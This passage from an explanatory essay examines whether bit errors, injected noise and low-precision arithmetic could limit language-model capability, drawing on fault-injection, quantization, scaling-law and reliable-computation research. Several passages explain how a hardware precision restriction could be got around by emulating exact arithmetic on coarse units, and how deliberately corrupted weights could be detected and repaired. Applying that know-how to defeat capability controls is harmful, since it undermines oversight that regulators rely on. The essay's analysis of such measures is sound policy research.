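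Once engineers have measured p, they can forecast how often bit errors will make a model fail. But they have to measure it separately for each model, number format and part of the network, and p describes how often a model fails rather than how capable it is. With eight flips, about one run in seven was still completely normal.

Many of the failed runs in Chai and colleagues' experiment were crashes, which became the most common kind of failure as the number of flips rose. A GPU uses some numbers as memory addresses, and a wrong address often makes the program stop. Crashes are useless as a limit on ability because the user notices them and restarts the program.

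The silent errors, in which the program finished but produced at least one wrong token, had a different cause. Of the 200 that Chai and colleagues traced, 89 percent came from wrong numerical values. In one case, a bit flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. The GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models did part of their arithmetic in a 32-bit format. Flipping the top exponent bit of that format, bit 30, caused silent errors in about 24 percent of runs, compared with less than 1 percent for the low-order bits. Larger models had fewer failures overall than smaller ones from the same family, but on individual tasks the larger model was less reliable in 11 of 18 comparisons.

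### How an error spreads

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happens after a bit flips. Its tool, LLMFI, flips one bit per trial at a chosen place and moment. The experiments covered three models, each with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights, and 13 tasks, including multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Each question had ten trials for each combination of settings. The software always picked the most likely token, so any change in the answer came from the flip.

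A single random flip lowered average accuracy by at most about 4 points on multiple-choice tasks and 5 points on tasks with longer answers, but the effect again depended heavily on which bit flipped. The models ran in float16, a format with five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, where the worst flip multiplies a number by 65,536. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 84 percent without errors. It scored 62.8 percent when Huang and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of an activation while the model was processing the prompt, and at least 80.5 percent when they flipped any other bit.

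Flipping the top bit causes a loss of about 21 points. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, so top-bit flips contribute about 1.3 points to the average loss. Huang and colleagues measured an average loss of 1.3 points for random flips at that stage, so the top bit can account for practically all of it.

The timing of a flip matters because a model writes its answer one token at a time. On multiple-choice questions the first token is usually the whole answer, so flips did harm just before that token and almost none after it. On longer answers, it also mattered whether the flip hit an activation or a weight. A wrong activation directly affects only one forward pass, and if the model still picks the right token, the damage may end there. A wrong weight stays wrong for the rest of the answer. On a set of programming problems, average accuracy was 42.4 percent without errors, 40.2 percent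 after a flip in an activation while the model read the prompt, and 38.2 percent after a flip in a weight.

Some tokens are also more critical than others. Huang and colleagues injected 100 errors at every fourth step of the answer to one mathematics problem. At most steps the model still got the problem right nearly every time, but at two steps its accuracy fell by up to 10 points. They suspect that at such steps the model writes a number it needs later in the calculation.

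Errors in the last three or four blocks did more harm than errors in earlier blocks, because fewer blocks remained to correct them. On Phi the difference was small, about 1 to 2 points. The most fragile part of the last block was the final step of its feed-forward layer, which compresses a long list of activations into a shorter one.

Huang and colleagues also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Flipped weights harmed this model less than they harmed an ordinary model from the same family, because many of the flips landed in experts that were not in use. Many of today's largest models have this design, so an estimate based on their total number of weights may overstate how often an error matters. The protection is uneven, though. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language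 Models* describes a very small group of experts that the rest of the model depends on heavily.

### Formats that limit the damage

Huang and colleagues found that models recovered from a bit flip best with integers, then float16, then 32-bit floats, and worst with bfloat16. This order makes sense because integers have no exponent and float16 has a short one. The 32-bit format has the same eight exponent bits as bfloat16, but a random flip is half as likely to hit the top one because the format has twice as many bits.

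*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) used 8-bit models on the grounds that a flip distorts a number more when the number has fewer bits. This is true of the lowest bit, which changed the example weight by 5 percent in the integer format and 0.6 percent in bfloat16, but not of the worst bit, which usually determines whether a model collapses under random errors.

Random flips are much less likely to ruin a model whose weights are stored as integers, which have no exponent bits, but they sometimes still do. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials with OPT-125M, a small model with 8-bit weights, at a rate of 3 flips per 10,000 bits, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. In most trials perplexity stayed close to normal, but in 26 trials (5.2 percent) it rose above 100, the paper's threshold for catastrophic failure.

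At the extreme, each weight has only one bit, so a flip can only swap one of two allowed values for the other. In experiments with two such language models, *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) reports that accuracy began to fall only when about 2 to 5 percent of the bits were wrong. When 10 percent were wrong, one of the models lost 3.7 to 12 points of accuracy, depending on how precisely it stored its activations. Llama-3.1-8B had begun to fail at an error rate more than 100 million times lower.

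When no single flip can do much harm, the total effect depends on thousands of small errors that partly average out, so the damaged copies resemble each other. Using bit errors as a gradual limit would therefore require keeping them out of the exponent. In Llama-3.2-1B, Ko and colleagues found that flips confined to sign or fraction bits had no significant effect until the rate reached one in 100,000. Errors in the fraction are always smaller than the number, so at higher rates they should act much like relative Gaussian noise. They would then offer few advantages over Gaussian noise, which is easier to adjust.

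### Why a few weights matter so much

Weights, like bits, differ in importance. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single weight, which they call a super weight, can raise a model's perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to guessing. Removing a weight means setting it to zero, so the damage comes from losing a value the network needs, whereas a top exponent flip does damage by making an ordinary weight enormous.

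Apple's *The Super Weight*, a summary for general readers, links these weights to "super activations". A super weight sits in the last step of an early feed-forward layer and helps produce an activation far larger than the rest. That activation stays in the residual stream, and later blocks have learned to work with it, so removing it gives all of them inputs unlike any in training. In terms of the curvature formula, a super weight is a direction in which the loss rises extremely steeply.

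Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, 2026) repeated the removal experiment and confirmed the collapse in all five models for which they used the published positions. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663 and accuracy on easy science questions fell from 61 to 27 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose more, from about 10 to 42,024, but accuracy fell only from 73 to 60.5 percent. A model can evidently lose the ability to write coherent text and still be fairly good at picking one of four answers.

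They also passed 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B and found that the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in activation every time, so the importance of these weights is a fixed feature of the trained model. But such weights are hard to identify by size. Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest weights in five other models and found no measurable effect.

Random errors at low rates will almost never hit a super weight. At one flip per billion bits, a given 16-bit weight has about a 1 in 60 million chance of being hit, so the collapses at such rates must come from exponent bits. The chance was much higher in the OPT-125M experiment, at about 0.24 percent per weight. At that rate, about 20 critical weights would be enough to explain failures in 5 percent of trials, although nobody has shown that this is the cause. Flips chosen for their effect do far more harm than random ones.

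### Cheap protections

Hardware makers already have many remedies for bit errors. Ko and colleagues describe the standard one, error-correcting memory. Current GPUs store 16 check bits with every 256 bits of data, and a common scheme uses them to correct any single flip per block and detect any two. At a rate of one in a billion, the 128 flips in the example model would almost certainly land in 128 different blocks, and the memory would correct them all. A developer who wanted unreliable memory to weaken a model would first have to switch this protection off. Even then, anyone who copied the stored weights could run them on ordinary hardware.

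Error-correcting memory cannot fix the errors if the developer corrupts the weights before storing them, because the hardware then calculates the check bits from the wrong values. But the most harmful errors are the easiest to spot. No normal weight is as large as 7 × 10³⁶, so a short program can find every such value and set it to zero. Each repair removes one weight out of billions, which rarely matters.

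*RangeGuard*, by Ko and colleagues, refines this idea. It divides the possible values into a few ranges and uses the existing check bits to protect a record of each number's range. If an error moves a number out of its range, the memory replaces it with a typical value from the correct range. In simulations with realistic clusters of errors, Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly its normal accuracy up to an error rate of one in 10 million, about a thousand times the rate at which the unprotected model's accuracy collapsed. The estimated slowdown was 0.008 percent. Meta's *Dr. DNA* instead checks the activations for abnormal patterns. Across ten models, it detected 95 percent of silent errors on average and repaired their effects, adding less than 2.5 percent to the running time.

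Fuengfusin and Tamukoh prevent extreme weights by passing each stored weight x through a function such as x/(1 + |x|), which always lies between −1 and 1, before the network uses it. An error that turns x into 10³⁶ then produces a weight of 1. This function raised the small classifier's average accuracy under bit errors from 38.6 to 90.6 percent and reduced the standard deviation from 37.3 to 3.2.

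That network had used the function from the start of its training, but a finished network can adopt a similar one with little effort. After five passes through the training data, a larger classifier scored 67 percent under bit errors, compared with 0.1 percent for the original. But at ten times the error rate, the larger classifier lost more than half its accuracy. Another option is to train a network under random bit errors, which is a form of noise training.

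Huang and colleagues tested ways to catch errors during a run. One method uses checksums. The software adds up the rows of a table of activations, multiplies the total by the weights, and checks that the result equals the sum of the ordinary outputs. Checking only the most fragile layers, which do about 31 percent of the matrix arithmetic, prevented 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy loss. Another method generates the first token twice and starts again if the two versions differ. It caught 82 percent of the harmful errors it was tested on and increased the time to the first token by 3.4 percent. It only works for transient errors, because a static error would produce the same wrong token twice.

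Static damage requires finding the faulty part. Karamat and colleagues make each block's contribution to the residual stream slightly stronger or weaker and measure the loss. The loss changes little if the block is healthy, but if the block is damaged, the loss rises sharply when its contribution is strengthened and falls when it is weakened. As few as 64 test questions were enough to identify the damaged block.

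In a test of the method on an 8-bit Llama model with 3 billion weights, flipping one particularly harmful bit cut accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 61 to 3.2 percent. Switching off the faulty block brought accuracy back to 51 percent, without any training or an undamaged copy for comparison. Replacing the corrupted weights with those from an undamaged copy recovered the full 61 percent.

Training can largely compensate for even a missing super weight. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* reports deleting the super weight from OLMo-1B and then training a small patch to a single row of weights, on a CPU rather than a GPU. The patch recovered about 93 percent of the lost performance through a different route in the network, without restoring the deleted weight, so someone repairing a model this way doesn't need to know the weight's original value.

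## Reduced numerical precision

Rounding, like Gaussian noise, adds a small error to nearly every weight. Because companies use rounding widely, its effects on current models are much better documented than those of injected noise.

### Scale, round, rescale

The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value. The software treats weights in groups, often of 128. For b bits, it divides the largest magnitude in the group by 2^(b−1) − 1 to get a step size s. It then divides each weight w by s and stores the nearest whole number q. When the model runs, the software multiplies q by s to get an approximate weight ŵ:

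s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

q = round(w / s)

ŵ = s × q

For a group of five weights whose largest is 0.5, the step is 0.0039 at 8 bits, 0.071 at 4 bits and 0.5 at 2 bits.

| Original weight | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| −0.31 | −0.311 | −0.286 | −0.5 |
| −0.20 | −0.201 | −0.214 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 0.130 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 0.071 | 0 |

Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding step, and so the typical error. If rounding errors act like small independent noise, the added loss grows with the square of the error, as in the curvature formula. Each bit removed should then add about four times as much loss as the one before.

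### Why outliers matter

The largest weight sets the step for the whole group. If the group above also contained a weight of 8, the 4-bit step would grow to 1.14 and all five original weights would round to zero. The 8-bit step would grow to 0.063, almost as coarse as the 4-bit step was without the outlier.

Real models have this problem in a milder form. In Llama 2 7B, the largest 5 percent of weights take up about half the range, according to *ICQuant* (2025), so every weight uses one bit just to cover that 5 percent. In *LegoLM* (2026), perplexity rose by 261,205 percent when every weight in Mistral-7B had to take one of eight allowed values, but by only 14 percent when the 1 percent of weights with the largest rounding errors kept their exact values. Storing a few exact values takes little space. *A Hardware-Aware, Per-Layer Methodology for Post-Training Quantization of Large Language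 Models* (2026) keeps about 0.3 percent of weights exact, which adds about 0.1 bits per weight.

Super weights add to the difficulty because they multiply the network's largest activations. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in one low-bit compression of Llama 2 7B, a single column containing a super weight caused 0.020 of the 0.067 increase in loss.

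Activations have outliers too. *LLM.int8()* (2022) found that as models grew, very large activations began to appear in most layers, and rounding methods suddenly started to fail at the same point. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) showed that scale does not inherently produce these outliers, which had looked like a natural limit on rounding large models. Later work credits that paper with controlling them through weight decay, a training setting.

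### How rounding differs from random noise

In the example, 4-bit rounding turns 0.04 into 0.071 on every run. Averaging the neuron's output over 100 runs leaves this error unchanged, whereas it would typically shrink an error of the same size caused by fresh Gaussian noise to a tenth.

Rounding errors also differ from noise in that engineers can choose them. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.13 and 0.04 and both incoming activations are 1, so the correct sum is 0.17. Rounding each weight to the nearest 4-bit value gives 0.143 + 0.071 = 0.214, which is 0.044 too high. Rounding 0.04 down to zero instead increases that weight's error but leaves the sum only 0.027 too low. GPTQ, a widely used method, applies this idea to whole layers. It runs sample text through the model and picks rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to the original. AWQ, another common method, uses the activations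 to find which weights most need protection from rounding error.

How much ability a 4-bit model loses therefore depends on how hard someone worked to preserve that ability, so "4 bits" does not specify a fixed amount of damage the way a sigma of 0.05 specifies a fixed amount of noise.

### What rounding costs current models

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies rounding in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The table shows average scores on five tests of mathematics, science and programming for four sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, with only the weights rounded. Each entry is the better of the GPTQ and AWQ results.

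| Model size | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | 47.4 | 38.1 |
| 7 billion | 63.3 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| 14 billion | 71.9 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 32 billion | 74.5 | 73.7 | 71.3 |

At 8 bits, the best methods lower the score by less than one point at every model size, even when they also round activations. The loss is still small at 4 bits. At 3 bits, the smallest model loses about 20% of its score and the largest about 4%.

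The best evidence for 2 bits is *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of 293 combinations of model and rounding settings. On five multiple-choice tests, Qwen3 models scored close to chance at 2 bits and were usable at 3. Performance therefore drops sharply when weight precision falls from 4 to 3 bits in small models and from 3 to 2 bits in larger ones.

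Rounding activations to 4 bits as well shifts the precision at which performance starts to fall sharply, and the results then depend heavily on the method. The 7-billion-weight model in the table scored 52.9 with one method and 2.9 with another, although both used 4 bits throughout. Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute this model's fragility to unusually large values in its attention layers.

Different abilities also fail at different levels of precision. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on 30 competition problems and 100 questions from each of several other tests.

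| Test | 16 bits | 4 bits (AWQ) | 3 bits (GPTQ) | 3 bits (AWQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 60 | 61 | 58 | 57 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 70 | 63 | 52 | 44 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 77 | 80 | 63 | 20 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 92 | 94 | 88 | 41 |

With so few questions, differences of a few points mean little, but the pattern at 3 bits is clear. With AWQ, the model kept nearly all of its score in knowledge and school mathematics but lost three quarters of its score in competition mathematics. At full precision, the competition problems took about 21,000 tokens of reasoning each, compared with about 1,100 for the school problems, so errors could occur at many more steps. The rounding method again made a large difference. For the larger Qwen3-30B, 3-bit rounding lowered the average reasoning score by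 0.1 points with GPTQ and by 10.4 with HQQ.

Rounding does not always lower a score. Qwen3-4B's score on LiveCodeBench, a harder programming test, rose from 15 to 34 percent when the model was rounded to 3 bits with a method called ParoQuant. Another model scored zero on the same test because of formatting problems, so Qwen3-4B's rise may reflect better formatting rather than better programs.

Reduced precision can also lengthen a model's reasoning. With 3-bit AWQ, Qwen3-4B wrote almost four times as much reasoning on average, and more than ten times as much for the short programs. Much of the extra text repeated earlier steps without making the answer more accurate. With 4-bit AWQ, the increase was only 8 percent.

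Zhou and colleagues sorted 14 tests into recalling facts, applying knowledge and multi-step reasoning. For each ability, they fitted a formula relating the number of bits to −ln(accuracy), with accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores zero. For Qwen3, their fit implies that going from 4 to 3 bits raises −ln(accuracy) by about 37 percent for reasoning and 25 percent for recall. For Llama 3, the increases are about 47 and 45 percent, so the two abilities are affected almost equally.

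At 2 bits the contrast was sharper. Qwen3 models with fewer than 2 billion weights failed at everything. In models with at least 4 billion, reasoning collapsed whatever the settings, but recall and application partly survived if the weights were rounded in small groups and the rounding method had enough sample text. This pattern is close to Bostrom's "stunting", but the evidence covers only one rounding method, GPTQ, and models of up to 14 billion weights.

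How much a model loses also depends on how it was trained. At 3 bits, QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason through reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on competition problems, while a model of the same size trained on another model's answers lost 10.

Quantization can also hurt performance on long inputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) tested five models on tasks that included inputs of more than 64,000 tokens. Performance fell by about 0.8 percent on average at 8 bits, and by as much as 59 percent at 4 bits. With one 4-bit method, Llama-3.1 70B lost 32 percent on a task where Qwen-2.5 72B lost little. The two models are almost the same size, so neither size nor the number of bits predicts the difference.

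### The scaling law for precision

The most ambitious attempt at prediction extends the scaling laws that developers use to plan training. These formulas estimate a model's loss L from its number of weights N and the number of tokens D in its training data:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

A, B, α and β are constants fitted to many training runs, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) trained 465 models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits to find out where the number of bits enters the formula. The main models had 30 to 220 million weights, and further tests used models with up to 1.7 billion.

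They found that a model trained with P-bit weights behaves like a smaller model trained at full precision. Its effective number of weights is

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(n − P/γ))

where γ sets how quickly extra bits stop helping and n is a small offset, which the paper's main text leaves out for simplicity. For weights, the fitted values are γ = 2.67 and n = 0.30. At 4 bits the exponential is e^(0.30 − 1.50), or about 0.30, so the model keeps about 70 percent of its effective size. If training also rounds the activations and the stored values that attention uses to look back at earlier tokens, each of these contributes a similar factor with its own constants, and the three factors multiply.

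| Bits in training | Effective size, weights only | Enlargement needed | Effective size, everything rounded | Enlargement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93% | 1.07 times | 83% | 1.2 times |
| 6 | 86% | 1.2 times | 61% | 1.6 times |
| 4 | 70% | 1.4 times | 19% | 5.2 times |

By this formula, a model trained with 4-bit weights would need about 10 billion of them to match the loss of a full-precision model with 7 billion weights trained on the same data. The 4-bit model would occupy about 5 gigabytes instead of 14, because each weight takes a quarter of the space. If everything were in 4 bits, not just the weights, the model would need about 37 billion weights, which would occupy about 18 gigabytes. Kumar and colleagues warn that the constants depend heavily on the set-up, so these figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates for a real 7-billion-weight model.

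For a model that someone trains at full precision and rounds afterwards, they add a separate term to the loss:

δ = C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59)

Removing one bit multiplies this extra loss by e^(1/0.59), or about 5.4, fairly close to the factor of four from the curvature argument. Doubling the number of weights reduces the extra loss by about 21 percent, but doubling the training data raises it by about 42 percent. Making both ten times as large raises it by about 46 percent. Kumar and colleagues concluded that beyond a certain amount of data, further training makes the rounded model worse.

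That conclusion has not held up well. It implies that the heavily trained models of the future will be more fragile, which would help anyone hoping to use rounding as a limit. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) followed open models of up to 32 billion weights through training runs of up to 15 trillion tokens. For most of SmolLM3's training, the damage from rounding stayed about the same as the training data grew. It rose sharply only near the end, when the developers reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

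Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained a small model themselves on between 10 and 100 billion tokens. Once the learning rate had come down, rounding did similar damage at every training length. They argue that the earlier experiments didn't separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the learning-rate schedule. They also found that averaging the weights from several training runs produced a model more robust to rounding than the model from any single run. A developer can therefore change how much rounding damages a model without changing its size or data. The learning-rate schedule might also explain part of the fragility that Springer and colleagues found when they added Gaussian noise to models with longer pretraining, although Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues studied only rounding.

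The formula for low-precision training has also needed correction. Kumar and colleagues fitted it to results from integer training, and *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that its predictions were far off for low-precision floating-point training. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) offers a possible reason, based on a much simpler kind of model. In linear regression, integer-like errors, whose size does not depend on the number being rounded, reduce the model's effective size, while floating-point errors, which are proportional to that number, only make the data less useful.

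The estimate of the most efficient precision has also fallen. Kumar and colleagues estimated that 7 to 8 bits give the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. *QuEST* (2025) used a better method of training networks to work at low precision and put the best trade-off at about 4 bits.

### A cost or a ceiling

If fewer bits act like fewer weights, a developer who must use low precision can get the same ability by building a larger model. In practice, a larger model can also make up for rounding after training. At 3 bits, the 32-billion-weight model that Liu, Sun and colleagues tested takes up about as much memory as the 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits, roughly 14.5 gigabytes, but it scored about 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench. A rule that allowed only 3-bit models would not stop developers from matching the smaller model unless it also limited size.

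The strongest evidence for a real ceiling comes from *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which trained models of up to 0.9 billion weights with NVFP4, a current 4-bit format. Using 4 bits in the forward pass reduced the effective number of weights by only 8 percent, but also added about 0.015 to the loss. Using 4 bits in the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, added at least another 0.008. According to the paper's formula, adding weights or data cannot remove these increases.

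A toy example in the paper shows how such a loss can persist. A single weight should be 0.25, but the network can only use whole numbers, so the best available value is 0. Training pushes the stored weight up until it rounds to 1, then pushes it back down. The rounded weight repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 however long training lasts, so it has the worse value a quarter of the time.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of this ceiling. With unlimited weights and data, a 16-bit model would approach a loss of 2.546, and a 4-bit model could get no lower than about 2.569. A 16-bit model would reach 2.569 with, for example, 440 billion weights, slightly more than the largest Llama 3 model has, and 18 trillion training tokens. No model trained entirely at 4 bits could match a 16-bit model that went beyond that point. This estimate extends the formula to models about 500 times larger than any that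 Kim and colleagues trained, so the true figure could be very different. The amount added to the loss also depends on the method. For an older 4-bit format, tested on smaller models of another design, the forward pass added 0.034 to 0.040.

Even if the ceiling is real, it applies only to developers who stay at 4 bits. The 8-bit format that Kim and colleagues tested added only about 0.002 in the forward pass, and their law predicts that developers with larger budgets do best with higher precision. To keep developers below the ceiling, a regulator would have to stop them from using more precise arithmetic.

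### Rebuilding exact arithmetic from coarse units

One way to do that might be to sell only chips that multiply low-precision numbers. But software can combine coarse multiplications into precise ones, much as people multiply long numbers by hand. Suppose a unit can multiply only two-digit numbers and the task is 0.7421 × 0.3856. Splitting 7421 into 74 and 21, and 3856 into 38 and 56, gives four products that the unit can handle:

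74 × 38 = 2812

74 × 56 = 4144

21 × 38 = 798

21 × 56 = 1176

Shifting each product to its proper decimal place and adding gives 0.2812 + 0.004144 + 0.000798 + 0.00001176 = 0.28615376, which is exactly right.

The Ozaki scheme does this for whole tables of numbers. It cuts the inputs into slices small enough for the coarse units to multiply without rounding error, then adds up the partial results (*DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, 2025). On many GPUs, the units that multiply 8-bit integers keep their running totals in 32 bits, so the totals stay exact too.

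The scheme needs extra multiplications, up to s² in total with s slices per input. Scientific software often uses 64-bit floating-point numbers, known as double precision. Matching that precision with 8-bit integers takes 7 or 8 slices if the numbers vary widely in size, according to *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026). That means up to 49 or 64 multiplications, though the software can skip those whose products are too small to affect the result.

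A newer version, Ozaki II, needs fewer coarse multiplications because it works with remainders. Any whole number from 0 to 1000 can be identified by its remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13. To multiply 12 by 14, a computer can multiply their remainders instead, which gives 0, 3 and 12, and the only number in that range with those remainders is 168. On 8-bit integer units, the scheme needs only one coarse multiplication for each divisor. It needs more on 8-bit floating-point units, where *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) counts 37 for each double-precision product in a typical configuration. Emulation is then faster than a chip's own double-precision units only if the coarse units are more than 37 times as fast.

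Some chips can emulate double-precision arithmetic fast enough for it to be useful. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, includes the method in its standard mathematics library, according to *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026). The company reports 200 trillion double-precision operations per second through emulation on its Rubin chips.

The floating-point version exists because NVIDIA reduced the speed of 8-bit integer arithmetic in some recent chips. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino and Ozaki, 2026) adapts the scheme to the floating-point units, which were still fast. Someone trying to get around a deliberate restriction could do the same, as long as the chip still has some kind of fast multiplication.

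Language models need much less than double precision. Multiplying two 16-bit integers takes four multiplications if each is split into two 8-bit pieces, or sixteen if each is split into four 4-bit pieces. A chip limited to 4-bit integers could therefore still do 16-bit arithmetic, but it would need roughly sixteen times as many operations.

Splitting numbers does not help someone who has only the rounded weights. Precise arithmetic cannot recover 0.04 once it has been rounded to 0.071, so that person has to find the original weights or train the model further. Splitting also requires every coarse multiplication to be exact. If the units made random errors, those errors would carry over into the total, and the software would need another way to correct them.

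## What theory says about computing with unreliable parts

Software can rebuild precise arithmetic from coarse units that make no mistakes. Random failures are harder to correct, because a unit that checks the others may fail too. John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), showed that an engineer can still build a reliable machine from unreliable units if each one fails rarely enough. The lectures began a line of theory about when noise only adds to the resources a computation needs and when it makes the computation impossible.

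### Voting with faulty voters

The units are gates, components whose inputs and output are each on or off. A majority gate has three inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them share. Every gate gives the wrong output with probability e, independently of the other gates.

Suppose an engineer builds three copies of a circuit and feeds their outputs into a majority gate. The three outputs should be the same, but each is wrong with probability p. The chance that at least two are wrong is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 3p² − 2p³. The final output is wrong if most copies are wrong and the gate works, or if most copies are right and the gate fails. Adding the two chances gives

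new error = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

The engineer can then build three copies of this whole arrangement, take another vote, and so on. The table starts with a signal that is wrong 10 percent of the time.

| Rounds of voting | Error if e = 0.01 | Error if e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 22% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 27% |
| 3 | 1.06% | 31% |
| 4 | 1.03% | 34% |

With e = 0.01, the error rate settles at about 1.03 percent, barely above the 1 percent that the last gate contributes on its own. Without voting, a signal that passed through 100 such gates in a row would be wrong about 43 percent of the time. With e = 0.2, each vote introduces more errors than it removes, and the error rate drifts towards 50 percent.

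To find the dividing line, write p as ½ − d, so that d is the signal's advantage over a coin toss. The formula becomes

new d = (1 − 2e)(1.5d − 2d³)

When d is small, voting multiplies the advantage by 1.5 and the gate's own faults multiply it by 1 − 2e. The product exceeds 1 only if e is below 1/6. The cubic term reduces the gain for larger d, so voting never improves a signal if e is 1/6 or more. When e is small, repeated voting brings the error to about e + 3e².

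### The price of reliability

Voting only reduces errors among copies of the same signal. A gate that computes something combines different signals, and an error in any of them can make its output wrong, so in the worst case the error grows from p to e + 3p. Von Neumann therefore alternated computing gates with voting gates. The complete construction requires e to be below 0.0073, and it roughly triples the number of gates for each step added to the computation. A calculation of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, which von Neumann estimated to be somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

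A second construction, which needs far fewer parts, replaces every wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle counts as on if at least 93 percent of its wires are on and as off if at most 7 percent are. After each working stage, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and combines them in small groups, which pushes a drifting bundle back towards all on or all off. If gates fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires gives an unclear or wrong signal about 3 percent of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 wires does so about 3 times in 10 billion.

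Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Making the bundles 25 percent wider would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable. Such bundles were impractical with the hardware of 1952, but this scaling makes it harder to cap capability with noise. Failures become exponentially rarer as the bundles widen, so a much longer computation needs only slightly wider bundles. As long as the noise is below the threshold, someone with enough hardware can do any calculation that a perfect machine can.

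### Where reliability becomes impossible

Von Neumann's limit of 1/6 applied only to majority voting, so another design might tolerate more noise. Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable computation by formulas in the presence of noise*, gave the first proof that enough noise prevents reliable computation in every design. The proof measures how much information about an input survives each gate, so it applies to gates of any type, but it does not find the exact limit. For three-input gates, it rules out reliable computation only when e is at least 1/3.

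Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that 1/6 is the exact noise limit for reliable computation with three-input gates of any kind. Their result covers formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. "Reliable" here means that the output is right more often than wrong by some fixed margin, for every function and every input.

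The proof relies on the number of gates an input must pass through. At most nine inputs can reach a formula's output through two or fewer three-input gates, so in a function of ten inputs at least one has to pass through three. When e is 1/6 or more, no gate can preserve that input's value better than a majority gate would. If e = 0.2, applying the voting formula three times to a perfect signal gives an error of 30 percent, so every formula for a function of ten or more inputs is wrong at least that often for some combination of input values. For a function of about 20,000 inputs, the minimum error is 42 percent.

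Gates with more inputs tolerate more noise. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact limit for formulas whose gates have any odd number of inputs k:

limit = ½ − 2^(k−2) / (k × M)

M is the number of ways to choose (k − 1)/2 things from k − 1.

| Inputs per gate | Failure rate at which reliable computation becomes impossible |
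|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 23.3% |
| 7 | 27.1% |
| 101 | 43.8% |
| 1,001 | 48.0% |

The limit also depends on the type of gate. With only two-input NAND gates, which switch off when both inputs are on, it is about 8.9 percent, according to Evans and Pippenger (1998) in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*.

An artificial neuron can have thousands of inputs, so these results suggest that a network could in principle keep working under very heavy noise. But they describe the best machine anyone could design for a known failure rate, and language models aren't normally trained to tolerate failures. A language model may therefore break down at a noise level far below the limit. The theorems show only that some network could still do the same task at that noise level.

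These results also don't help much in choosing a noise level. Below the limit, any function can be computed with enough hardware, and above it, only functions of a few inputs can. In this theory, no noise level blocks dangerous abilities while allowing harmless ones, unless the dangerous ones happen to need more hardware than anyone can afford.

The amount of correction needed near zero noise is also uncertain. For e = 0.001, Hajek and Weller estimate that the known method uses about 31 percent of a circuit's layers for correction, while the proven minimum is 0.2 percent. They add that the 1/6 result assumes "reliably unreliable" gates, which each fail at exactly the known rate. For gates that may fail less often than their maximum rate, reliable computation had been proven possible only for maximum rates up to about 8.4 percent.

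### Gaussian noise and the code in grid cells

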